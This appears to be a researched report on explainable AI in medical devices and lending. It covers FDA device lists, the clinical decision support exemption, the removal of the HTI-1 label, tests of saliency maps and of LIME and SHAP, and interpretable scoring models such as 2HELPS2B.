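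The United Kingdom relies on general principles for managing models. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, discussed these principles with firms in late 2025. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that meetings with chief risk officers covered explainability, data quality and monitoring. In separate meetings, new banks, global banks and insurers broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI, though regulated firms have an interest in avoiding new rules.

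## How far have hospitals and medical device makers adopted explainable AI?

By late 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, but its public list doesn't record which explain their results. Unlike American lenders, hospitals have no legal duty to give reasons, so what a doctor sees depends largely on the type of product and what its maker chose to display.

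### The devices on the market

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. The most recent decision dates from 29 June, so the list is about two months behind. The FDA warns that the list isn't comprehensive, because the agency finds devices by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries.

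Of the 1,451 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, 1,104 (76%) were radiology products. When the total was just over 1,000, Health Imaging's *FDA has approved over 1,000 clinical AI applications* counted 758 devices in radiology, 101 in cardiology and 35 in neurology, with another 60 heart products listed under radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 analysis of the whole list, which found few devices in many specialties that do a large share of American clinical work.

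Some of these products do not look for disease. Carey, in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, reports that software for processing and managing images was the largest group among 211 newly listed devices, with 58 clearances. Doctors have less need for an explanation when a program sharpens a scan than when it flags one as suspicious.

Nearly all the devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* put the share at 96% when the list had 1,247 entries. 510(k) clearance gives a company little reason to add explanations that the older product lacked.

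It is also hard for outsiders to find out how a device works. The FDA publishes a summary for each one but, as Carey notes, omits most of what the company submitted. Among the 1,016 devices on the list in December 2024, the public documents for 158 contained no detail about the AI, and those for another 291 used only basic terms without describing the algorithm. Those for the remaining 567 mentioned machine learning, deep learning or a particular type of neural network. A hospital learns very little even from these terms, since "deep learning" describes thousands of different models. Evidence of benefit is even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices with studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

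### What clinicians see

Some products give a result without explaining it. LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018 under the name IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. The result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months. The product is meant for clinics without a specialist, where the doctor may be unable to judge the photograph, so a heat map might not help much and the doctor has to trust the clinical study behind the device.

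Other products only change the order in which doctors look at scans. If triage software detects signs of a possible stroke or collapsed lung, it alerts a specialist or moves the scan up the queue. The FDA's classification rule describes this type of software as a device that does not mark or highlight any location in the original image. So a maker in this category can't simply add a box around the suspicious area, even if its network could produce one. The restriction makes some sense, because the software is supposed to speed up the radiologist's own reading without steering it. But a radiologist who finds nothing on a flagged scan can't tell whether the software was wrong or had picked up something easy to miss.

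Detection software marks the location of suspected abnormalities with boxes, outlines or heat maps. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a South Korean product for chest X-rays, colours suspicious areas and gives each type of abnormality a score. Lunit's American triage product sends an alert instead. Two hospitals can therefore use closely related software but see very different amounts of supporting information, more because of regulation than because of what the network can do.

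Risk scores in the patient record more often come with reasons. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, offers a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate. Staff can open a list of the measurements that contributed most to the score, such as breathing rate or blood pressure. This resembles the list of reasons in a lender's notice. A nurse can check a listed reading against the patient and may find, for example, that a sensor has slipped off.

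### When an explanation can replace FDA review

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can check the grounds for the advice. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance isn't binding, but developers use it to judge whether they need the agency's permission to sell a product. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

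- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with the kind of medical information that doctors ordinarily discuss, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

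The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes images, so the software that flagged the suspicious chest scan can't qualify, however clear its explanations are. Because about three-quarters of AI devices are for radiology, the exemption gives most makers no incentive to make their devices explainable.

The FDA also denies the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead people to follow bad advice or miss a problem because no alert appeared. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore counts as a medical device even if it lists every reading the alarm is based on.

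Software that gives one specific answer rather than a list of options normally fails the third condition. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples show that a small change can bring a product back under its oversight.

| Software the FDA would leave alone | Change that brings it under FDA oversight |
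|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate action |

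The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition about independent review by stating who should use the software and for which patients, which inputs it needs, and how they developed and tested it. They should describe the data well enough for doctors to judge whether it represents their patients. The output should also include facts about the individual case, such as missing or unexpected values. Developers can take another approach if it lets the doctor review the basis for the advice. The recommendation applies "regardless of the complexity of the software" and whether or not it is proprietary.

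One of the agency's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure by matching the patient's record to published guidelines, passes easily. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient meets the criteria for each treatment, and points out any missing information, so a doctor can open the guidelines and check the match.

In another example, software reads a patient's record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and discloses its purpose, intended users and a summary of its performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, because the doctor can't see exactly which information it took from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

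The agency doesn't require exempt software to be an interpretable model. It lists AI and machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, and asks only for a summary of the general approach. A black box might qualify if it came with good documentation and a list of the variables that mattered most for each patient, which a method such as SHAP could supply. The guidance mentions testing whether users can understand the software, but not testing whether the listed variables really drove the recommendation.

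That omission matters more here than elsewhere because a wrong list misleads the doctor and also helps keep the product out of FDA review, where someone might have noticed the problem. The kidney software carries little of this risk, because the guideline exists independently and the doctor can read it. A model that learned its own rules has no such document. As Selbst and Barocas argued, a doctor may be able to read such a rule and still not know whether it makes medical sense.

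The boundary is somewhat uncertain. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical, and that the guidance covers only tools for professionals. The FDA made the main revisions on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes as unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revisions as a way to cut regulation and promote innovation in AI.

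### Transparency principles for devices

For products that do count as devices, the FDA published transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024. The regulators ask makers to consider who needs information (patients and hospital managers as well as doctors), what they need, and when and where to provide it. For instance, a warning that the software performs poorly on children is more useful on the screen during an examination than in the manual.

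The regulators treat explanation as one part of transparency. They want makers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. A maker that can't describe the logic can still follow the principles by disclosing the rest. The principles aren't binding, and they are looser than the EU AI Act, which requires that users be able to interpret a high-risk system's output.

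Generative AI may need different treatment. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risks of devices that use it, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Guidance on AI is also among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026). American bank regulators have left generative models out of their main guidance for now.

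### The disclosure rule for patient records

Many hospitals get predictive tools as part of their record software. A separate federal rule has covered these tools when the software is certified under a voluntary programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

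From January 2025, developers had to give users access to 31 facts about each predictive tool. People often compare this set of facts to a nutrition label. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists facts such as the tool's developer and funder, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training and test data, and whether it uses demographic information. Developers had to provide this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. They also had to manage the tools' risks.

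The label describes the model as a whole and doesn't explain individual predictions. A nurse might learn from the label that a sepsis model was trained only on adults, but not why the model raised an alarm for a particular patient.

These duties end on 28 December 2026, when most of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5, takes effect. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes both the label and the duty to manage risk. The whole rule, which also drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, will save an estimated $1.55 billion. ONC had proposed dropping 34 criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. It decided to keep most of those, but still removed the label.

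Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay that criticises the change, summarises ONC's reasons for it. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed removing the label. Some commenters argued that its real readers were the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety.

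That reply is good because these staff do much the same work as a bank's validators, and how often doctors open the label at the bedside is a poor measure of its value to them. ONC's point about the FDA is also weak, because many predictive tools in patient records fall outside the FDA's device review.

The label won't disappear entirely, though. A developer that wants the Cures Act exemption still has reason to tell doctors about its training data and testing, since the FDA recommends this for independent review. But nobody routinely checks those disclosures, because developers don't submit exempt software to the agency. Hospitals can also require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises, though a large hospital group can probably insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital.

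The essay also recommends that hospitals record how often staff override a tool. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, which rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. People could see from these figures that the AI was approving far too few requests, even without understanding the model.

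### What hospitals and doctors report

Hospitals vary in how ready they are to do this checking themselves. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. They found that 65% used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the developer of their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. The survey was done before the label became compulsory, so it can't show whether the label helped, but it suggests that many hospitals were relying on their suppliers' assurances.

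Doctors' use of AI has grown quickly, mostly for paperwork. In a late 2024 American Medical Association survey of 1,183 physicians, 66% said they used some form of AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. When asked which regulatory step would do most to increase their trust, 47% chose more oversight. This preference fits the way doctors already treat drugs and scanners, but because the question was about regulation, it doesn't show that they were indifferent to explanations.

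Research on explainable AI has had trouble reaching the clinic, partly because researchers seldom involve clinicians. In *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (2022), Chen, Gomez and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on explainable AI for medical images, published between 2012 and 2021. None of the papers reported asking the intended users what they needed before designing the method, and only a few tested the explanations on users afterwards. Most teams built what was computationally feasible. The review predates the latest products, but the problem it describes is recognisable in heat maps that don't show what the software found.

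## Do after-the-fact explanations describe what the model does?

A heat map or a list of reasons can look sensible and still misrepresent the model. Researchers don't know how a black box reached its output, so they can only test explanations indirectly. They damage a model to see whether the explanation changes, build a model whose workings they already know, or alter the inputs that supposedly mattered and run the model again. Between 2018 and 2022, many popular methods did badly in these tests. Work from 2025 and 2026 has found similar problems on loan data, but better results for some chest X-ray heat maps.

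### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heat map can't explain what a network has learned if the map stays the same after that learning is erased. They replaced the weights of networks trained on everyday images with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and redrew the maps at each step. In a separate test, they trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images.

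Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, as they should. So did plain gradient maps, which mark the pixels where a tiny change would most affect the score. But Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which draw sharper pictures, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without having learned anything, so they could show a convincing outline of a bird even if the network could not recognise birds.

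Integrated gradients, the method many lenders use for neural networks, still produced maps with a visible bird after several rounds of scrambling. But the maps no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the label. Someone judging them by eye could easily have missed this.

Passing the test shows only that a method's maps depend on the weights, not that they mark the right places. Failure is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop marked the correct object, and its maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network. The original result therefore depended partly on the pictures, because in a photograph of a single bird, an outline of the bird is roughly right for almost any network.

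### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency-map methods on chest X-rays of patients with and without a collapsed lung or pneumonia. It scored how well each map matched the area of disease marked on the X-ray, with 1 as a perfect match. For collapsed lungs, the best method, XRAI, scored 0.224 and the worst 0.024. A network trained to outline the disease scored 0.404.

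They also tried a single fixed map, the average of the outlines from other patients. Although it did not use the patient's own X-ray, it matched or beat most of the methods for collapsed lungs, with a score of 0.142. For pneumonia it scored 0.465, and only XRAI did better, with 0.519.

XRAI then failed the scrambling test, because its maps changed too little after the network had lost everything it had learned. Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop passed, and Guided Backprop's pass is further evidence that the result of this test depends on the images. Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps. For collapsed lungs, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.98 for the networks that drew outlines. Each of the eight methods failed at least one of the four criteria.

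These criteria don't all measure faithfulness, though. If a network recognised collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map would mark the tube and score badly for location. Two networks may also rely on different signs of the same disease, in which case their maps ought to differ. Arun and colleagues accept that maps need not agree across networks, but consider some consistency desirable.

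Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) faced the same ambiguity in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. One group of radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality, and a second group repeated the task to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven saliency methods, but on average it overlapped with the first group's outlines about a quarter less than the second group did. Its overlap was 76% lower than the second group's for lung lesions, which are often small, but 56% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

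The oddest result was for medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heat map's brightest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The network may have recognised the devices from something else in the picture, or the map may have highlighted the wrong area. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably made thin tubes harder to locate. Saporta and colleagues write that it is hard to know whether the network or the heat-map method was at fault.

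Covering parts of the image can help to tell these explanations apart. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) covers a chest X-ray one patch at a time, in 256 runs of the model, and checks whether the brightest patches on the heat map are the ones that change the output. It also compares the maps with the outlines published by Saporta and colleagues, and with boxes in random positions. The conventional chest X-ray classifiers passed all three tests, but every vision-language model, a type that produces text about an image, failed at least one. A radiologist therefore has more reason to trust a heat map from a conventional classifier than one from these newer models.

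*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, points out that covering a patch with one fixed value can also distort the result. The network has rarely seen a scan with a blank square, so its score may change because of the square rather than what it hides. Filling the patch with something realistic reduces the problem. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, leaving the patch out of the calculation is better, but researchers in medical imaging seldom do this.

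### Hiding a discriminatory model

LIME and SHAP also rely on unrealistic inputs, which a dishonest lender could exploit. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), using German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants' records. They built a model that judged applicants purely by gender, then added a detector to distinguish real records from the altered ones that LIME and SHAP create. The combined model applied the gender rule to records the detector classified as real, and a harmless rule, based on loan payments as a share of income, to the rest.

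LIME ranked the harmless input as most important for 91% of the test applicants, and SHAP did the same for 85%. The version designed to fool LIME made the same decision as the gender rule for every applicant. The version designed to fool SHAP matched the rule for 80%, because the detector sometimes misclassified real applicants as artificial.

The trick works only if the detector is fairly accurate, and a model designed to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. This particular model would also be easy to catch by comparing real approval rates, because it treats all men alike and all women alike. A validator with access to the code could find the detector. The danger is greatest when an outsider can only send records to a secret model and has no data on its actual decisions. In that case, a LIME or SHAP explanation that shows no bias is poor evidence that the model doesn't discriminate. Researchers are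 still proposing defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk, still lists the attack among the limits of both methods.

### When methods disagree

Even when a lender acts in good faith, two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

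Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. Their data from the COMPAS risk score had seven inputs, so any two lists of the five most important inputs had to share at least three. The fairly good overlap between the methods' lists therefore proves little. The methods agreed much less about the order of the inputs and the direction of their effects. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings ran in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, which has 20 inputs.

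When practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of their responses they either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) still found disagreement between methods. On the German Credit dataset, LIME and SHAP shared only six of their ten most important inputs. Even two versions of SHAP that picked the same ten inputs ranked only seven of them in the same positions.

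LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because LIME describes how the score changes near the applicant, while SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group. Suppose predicted risk climbs steeply until a borrower owes $20,000 and then levels off. For someone who owes $30,000, SHAP would attribute a large share of the risk score to debt and LIME would attribute almost none. SHAP suits a notice that explains why this person did worse than others, while LIME is more useful to someone wondering whether to pay off $1,000.

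A LIME explanation is still only as accurate as its straight-line approximation of the model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that in 20.3% of LIME's explanations, the line accounted for less than half of the variation in the model's output near the case being explained. A lender can calculate how much of the variation the line accounts for in each case and discard explanations where it fits badly.

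Recent studies also conflict about which method is more stable, partly because they vary different things. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gives LIME lower stability scores than SHAP, including on the German Credit dataset. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* sorted numerical inputs into bands and found that SHAP's values changed more than LIME's. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rates both as highly unstable for a neural network on two financial datasets, one on home-equity loans. DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internal values, did better. A lender that wants stable reasons therefore has to decide which changes they should withstand and test for those.

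### Models that are equally good but rely on different inputs

Retraining a model can change its explanations. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models that predict credit card defaults in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs tended to keep their ranks, but others moved considerably. The paper advises lenders to give extra scrutiny to important inputs with unstable ranks before using them in explanations to customers.

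*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that better software can't remove this instability when inputs are closely related. Suppose that card balance and the share of the credit limit in use rise and fall together. A bank could train two models that predict equally well, one relying mainly on the balance and the other on the share in use. A faithful ranking would put a different input first for each model, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. So a method that must say which of the two inputs matters more can't be both faithful and stable.

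The bank can avoid this problem by not ranking the two inputs against each other. Many lenders already do something similar when they merge related inputs into one reason. The theorem is also a smaller problem for adverse action notices than it may appear, because the law requires reasons based on the model the lender used, not on every model it might have trained. A borrower who applies again after the model is updated may get a different reason, and both reasons can be true. The theorem matters more to a validator who wants to claim that balance is a more important cause of refusals than the share of credit in use.

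### Why a large share isn't advice

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a different limit, which applies even to a single fixed model. People who use SHAP or integrated gradients to predict what would happen if one input changed slightly can't be sure of doing better than random guessing unless they know something more about the model. The same is true of any method whose shares must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score, and which treats each input separately when the model simply adds up their effects.

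An example with one input shows why. The reference borrower owes $10,000 and has a risk of 0.20, while the applicant owes $30,000 and has a risk of 0.50. Debt is the only input, so its share must be the full difference in risk, 0.30. If risk rises steadily between those two points, paying off $1,000 would lower the applicant's risk. But if risk climbs to 0.60 at $25,000 and then falls steadily to 0.50 at $30,000, paying off $1,000 would raise it to 0.52. The share is 0.30 in both cases because it depends only on the two end points.

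The result assumes that the model can behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere, and that the reference group includes people outside the applicant's immediate neighbourhood. Neural networks of ordinary size meet the first assumption. Linear models don't, and neither do models with a restriction many banks impose, that predicted risk may never fall as debt rises. That restriction rules out the hump in the example, but a restricted model could still be flat around $30,000, so a large share for debt wouldn't guarantee that a small repayment helps.

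A proof about all possible models might not matter for the ones people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing when used to predict whether raising an input would raise the output. On simple tables of data, plain gradients and LIME could do better, but on images every method was close to guessing. The experiments didn't cover the tree ensembles that many lenders use.

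SHAP can still correctly describe how an applicant differs from a reference group, which is what lenders usually use it for. But someone who reads "Excessive obligations in relation to income" in an adverse action notice will conclude that paying off debt would help. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the purposes of these notices, which include preventing discrimination, affect what people may take a stated reason to mean. On that view, a lender can't show that a notice is accurate just by showing that its SHAP values are correct.

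### Questions with reliable answers

Post-hoc methods can avoid some of these problems. Tree SHAP's shares, for example, are exact, so they don't vary from run to run. But as Sudjianto and Burakov point out, exactness means only that the shares account for the chosen comparison, not that the comparison is appropriate.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* makes a similar point about Kernel SHAP. The shares Kernel SHAP assigned to features added up almost perfectly in all 3,240 explanations, but the method forces them to, so this is not evidence that the shares are stable.

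People can also ask narrower questions. For example, a lender can change the debt figure and run the model again to find out whether paying off $1,000 would help. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated querying once someone has defined exactly what they want to know. They also prove that a plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to an input, as long as the change is small enough. FinRegLab's substitution test for the reasons in a notice follows the same approach. Such queries can't summarise 87 inputs in one list, but they don't require anyone to decide how to divide credit for the output among the inputs.

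### The COVID-19 detectors

An incomplete explanation can also be useful if it leads someone to a fault that they can then confirm. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of network that several teams had reported as accurate early in the pandemic. Those teams had taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. In the rebuilt version, the 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. The network could therefore treat any consistent difference between the sources as a sign of the disease.

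The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its performance on X-rays from Spain. Heat maps suggested why, since they sometimes marked the lungs but often marked the letters labelling the left and right sides of the body, arrows, and the edges of the picture.

DeGrave and colleagues altered the images and confirmed what the heat maps had suggested. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the network was using the patient's position.

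At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, according to Imaging Technology News. It isn't clear whether the hospitals used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Testing on the Spanish X-rays had already exposed the problem without any explanation, but it didn't show what the network was relying on. Some shortcuts also work in more than one place, so a network could pass a test at a new hospital for the wrong reason. Patients' positions differed in similar ways in the American and Spanish data, so part of the performance that carried over to the Spanish data may have had nothing to do with disease.

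DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients. Their experiment supports using heat maps to look for faults, but it doesn't show that a network is sound when the map looks normal. If a network responded to a difference in how two hospitals' machines render lung tissue, the map would mark the lungs, as a radiologist would expect.

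## Can a model that people can read predict as well as a black box?

For tables of data, such as loan applications and patient records, a carefully built readable model usually predicts about as well as a black box. A lender or hospital that uses a readable model can explain decisions from the model itself, without post-hoc methods that may misdescribe it. But some of the most accurate "readable" models have thousands of parts, and there is much less evidence that readable models match black boxes on medical images.

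### The case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match a black box perfectly. If it did, it would reproduce the model's calculation for every applicant, and a bank could use it in place of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a refused applicant can't tell whether their explanation is one of the wrong ones.

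An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while being wrong about how the model produced them. ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race could approximate scores that COMPAS calculated without it.

This part of the argument is strongest against explanations that approximate the whole model. It is weaker against a counterfactual, which the bank can check by running the model again.

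Rudin argues that readable models don't necessarily predict worse than black boxes, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of missed payments. One of her examples is a project that used records going back to the 1890s to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved accuracy far more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them.

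If both steps hold, whoever deploys a black box should have to show that they need it. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Some American banks already compare complex credit models with traditional ones. However, a company could satisfy the weaker rule by building a poor interpretable model and reporting that it was less accurate.

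Companies have a commercial reason not to look for an accurate model that people can read. Rudin describes a model with three rules, using only age, sex and number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as the proprietary model COMPAS, and anyone could copy those rules for free.

Short models also leave less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 5% for the five-item arrest scorecard.

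### Why a simple model may exist

The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" in 2001 for the fact that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model, within some chosen family, whose error is at most a small amount ε above the lowest error:

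Rashomon set = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 loans and it gets 200 wrong. On another 1,000 loans from the same population, it could easily get 190 or 210 wrong by chance. So a second model that gets 203 of the first 1,000 loans wrong is not clearly worse, and there may be a huge number of models that do about as well.

Breiman nevertheless thought that accuracy generally required complexity. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that these two beliefs conflict. For example, a wiggly curve might relate debt to the risk of default. If shifting the curve slightly at every point barely reduces accuracy, it is surrounded by a band of curves that are about as accurate. When the band is wide enough, it contains a curve with only three or four steps, which a loan officer can read.

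Random outcomes make the band wider. Two borrowers can have identical credit files, and one of them then loses a job and defaults. No formula can separate them using only the file. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace how this leads analysts towards simple models:

1. Randomness in the outcomes makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another.
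2. Flexible models fit these accidents of the sample and do worse on new cases.
3. Analysts who test on new cases notice this and switch to a simpler family of models.
4. Within the simpler family, a larger share of all possible models is about equally good.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that an even simpler model with similar accuracy then probably exists. The argument holds even if a complicated process produced the data, because randomness in the data hides that complexity.

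No particular dataset is guaranteed to have a simple model that predicts as well as a complex one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves its result only under certain assumptions, and the simple family of models has to be able to approximate the complex one. How random an outcome looks also depends on the inputs. A lender that adds two years of daily bank transactions to the credit file might be able to predict some defaults that had looked random, and a complex model might be better at finding the pattern.

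Models that are equally accurate overall can still give different predictions for the same person. Rudin considers this an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them without losing accuracy. But that choice may decide whether a loan applicant near the cut-off is approved.

### A seizure score, line by line

Critically ill patients can have seizures that show up only on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording is expensive, so hospitals need to know whom to monitor and for how long. The 2HELPS2B score uses six findings.

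| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern that repeats more than twice a second | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves of the kind seen in epilepsy | 1 |
| Periodic discharges on one side of the brain or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of one of the patterns in the previous line | 1 |
| A past seizure, or a suspected recent one | 1 |
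| Brief rhythmic discharges that may themselves be part of a seizure | 2 |

Suppose a patient has had a seizure before (1 point), and the EEG shows periodic discharges on one side (1 point) that repeat 2.5 times a second (1 point). The total is 3, for a predicted risk of 50%. The formula is risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)), the same curve as for the arrest scorecard but shifted by two points.

A machine-learning program called RiskSLIM produced the score from 5,427 recordings. It looks for whole-number points that minimize the prediction error plus a penalty for each item used. With 20 candidate items and points from −10 to 10, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible scorecards, so the program has to rule out most of them without trying them.

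Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested it on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Patients who had seizures | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The score slightly underestimated the risk for everyone with at least one point. Its AUC was 0.804, compared with 0.819 in the original data. Struck and colleagues recommend one hour of recording for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and at least 24 hours for anything higher. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to routine recordings in Taiwan, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. The share of recordings followed by a seizure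 within a day rose from 12% for a score of 1 to 100% for 4 or more, but only five recordings scored that high.

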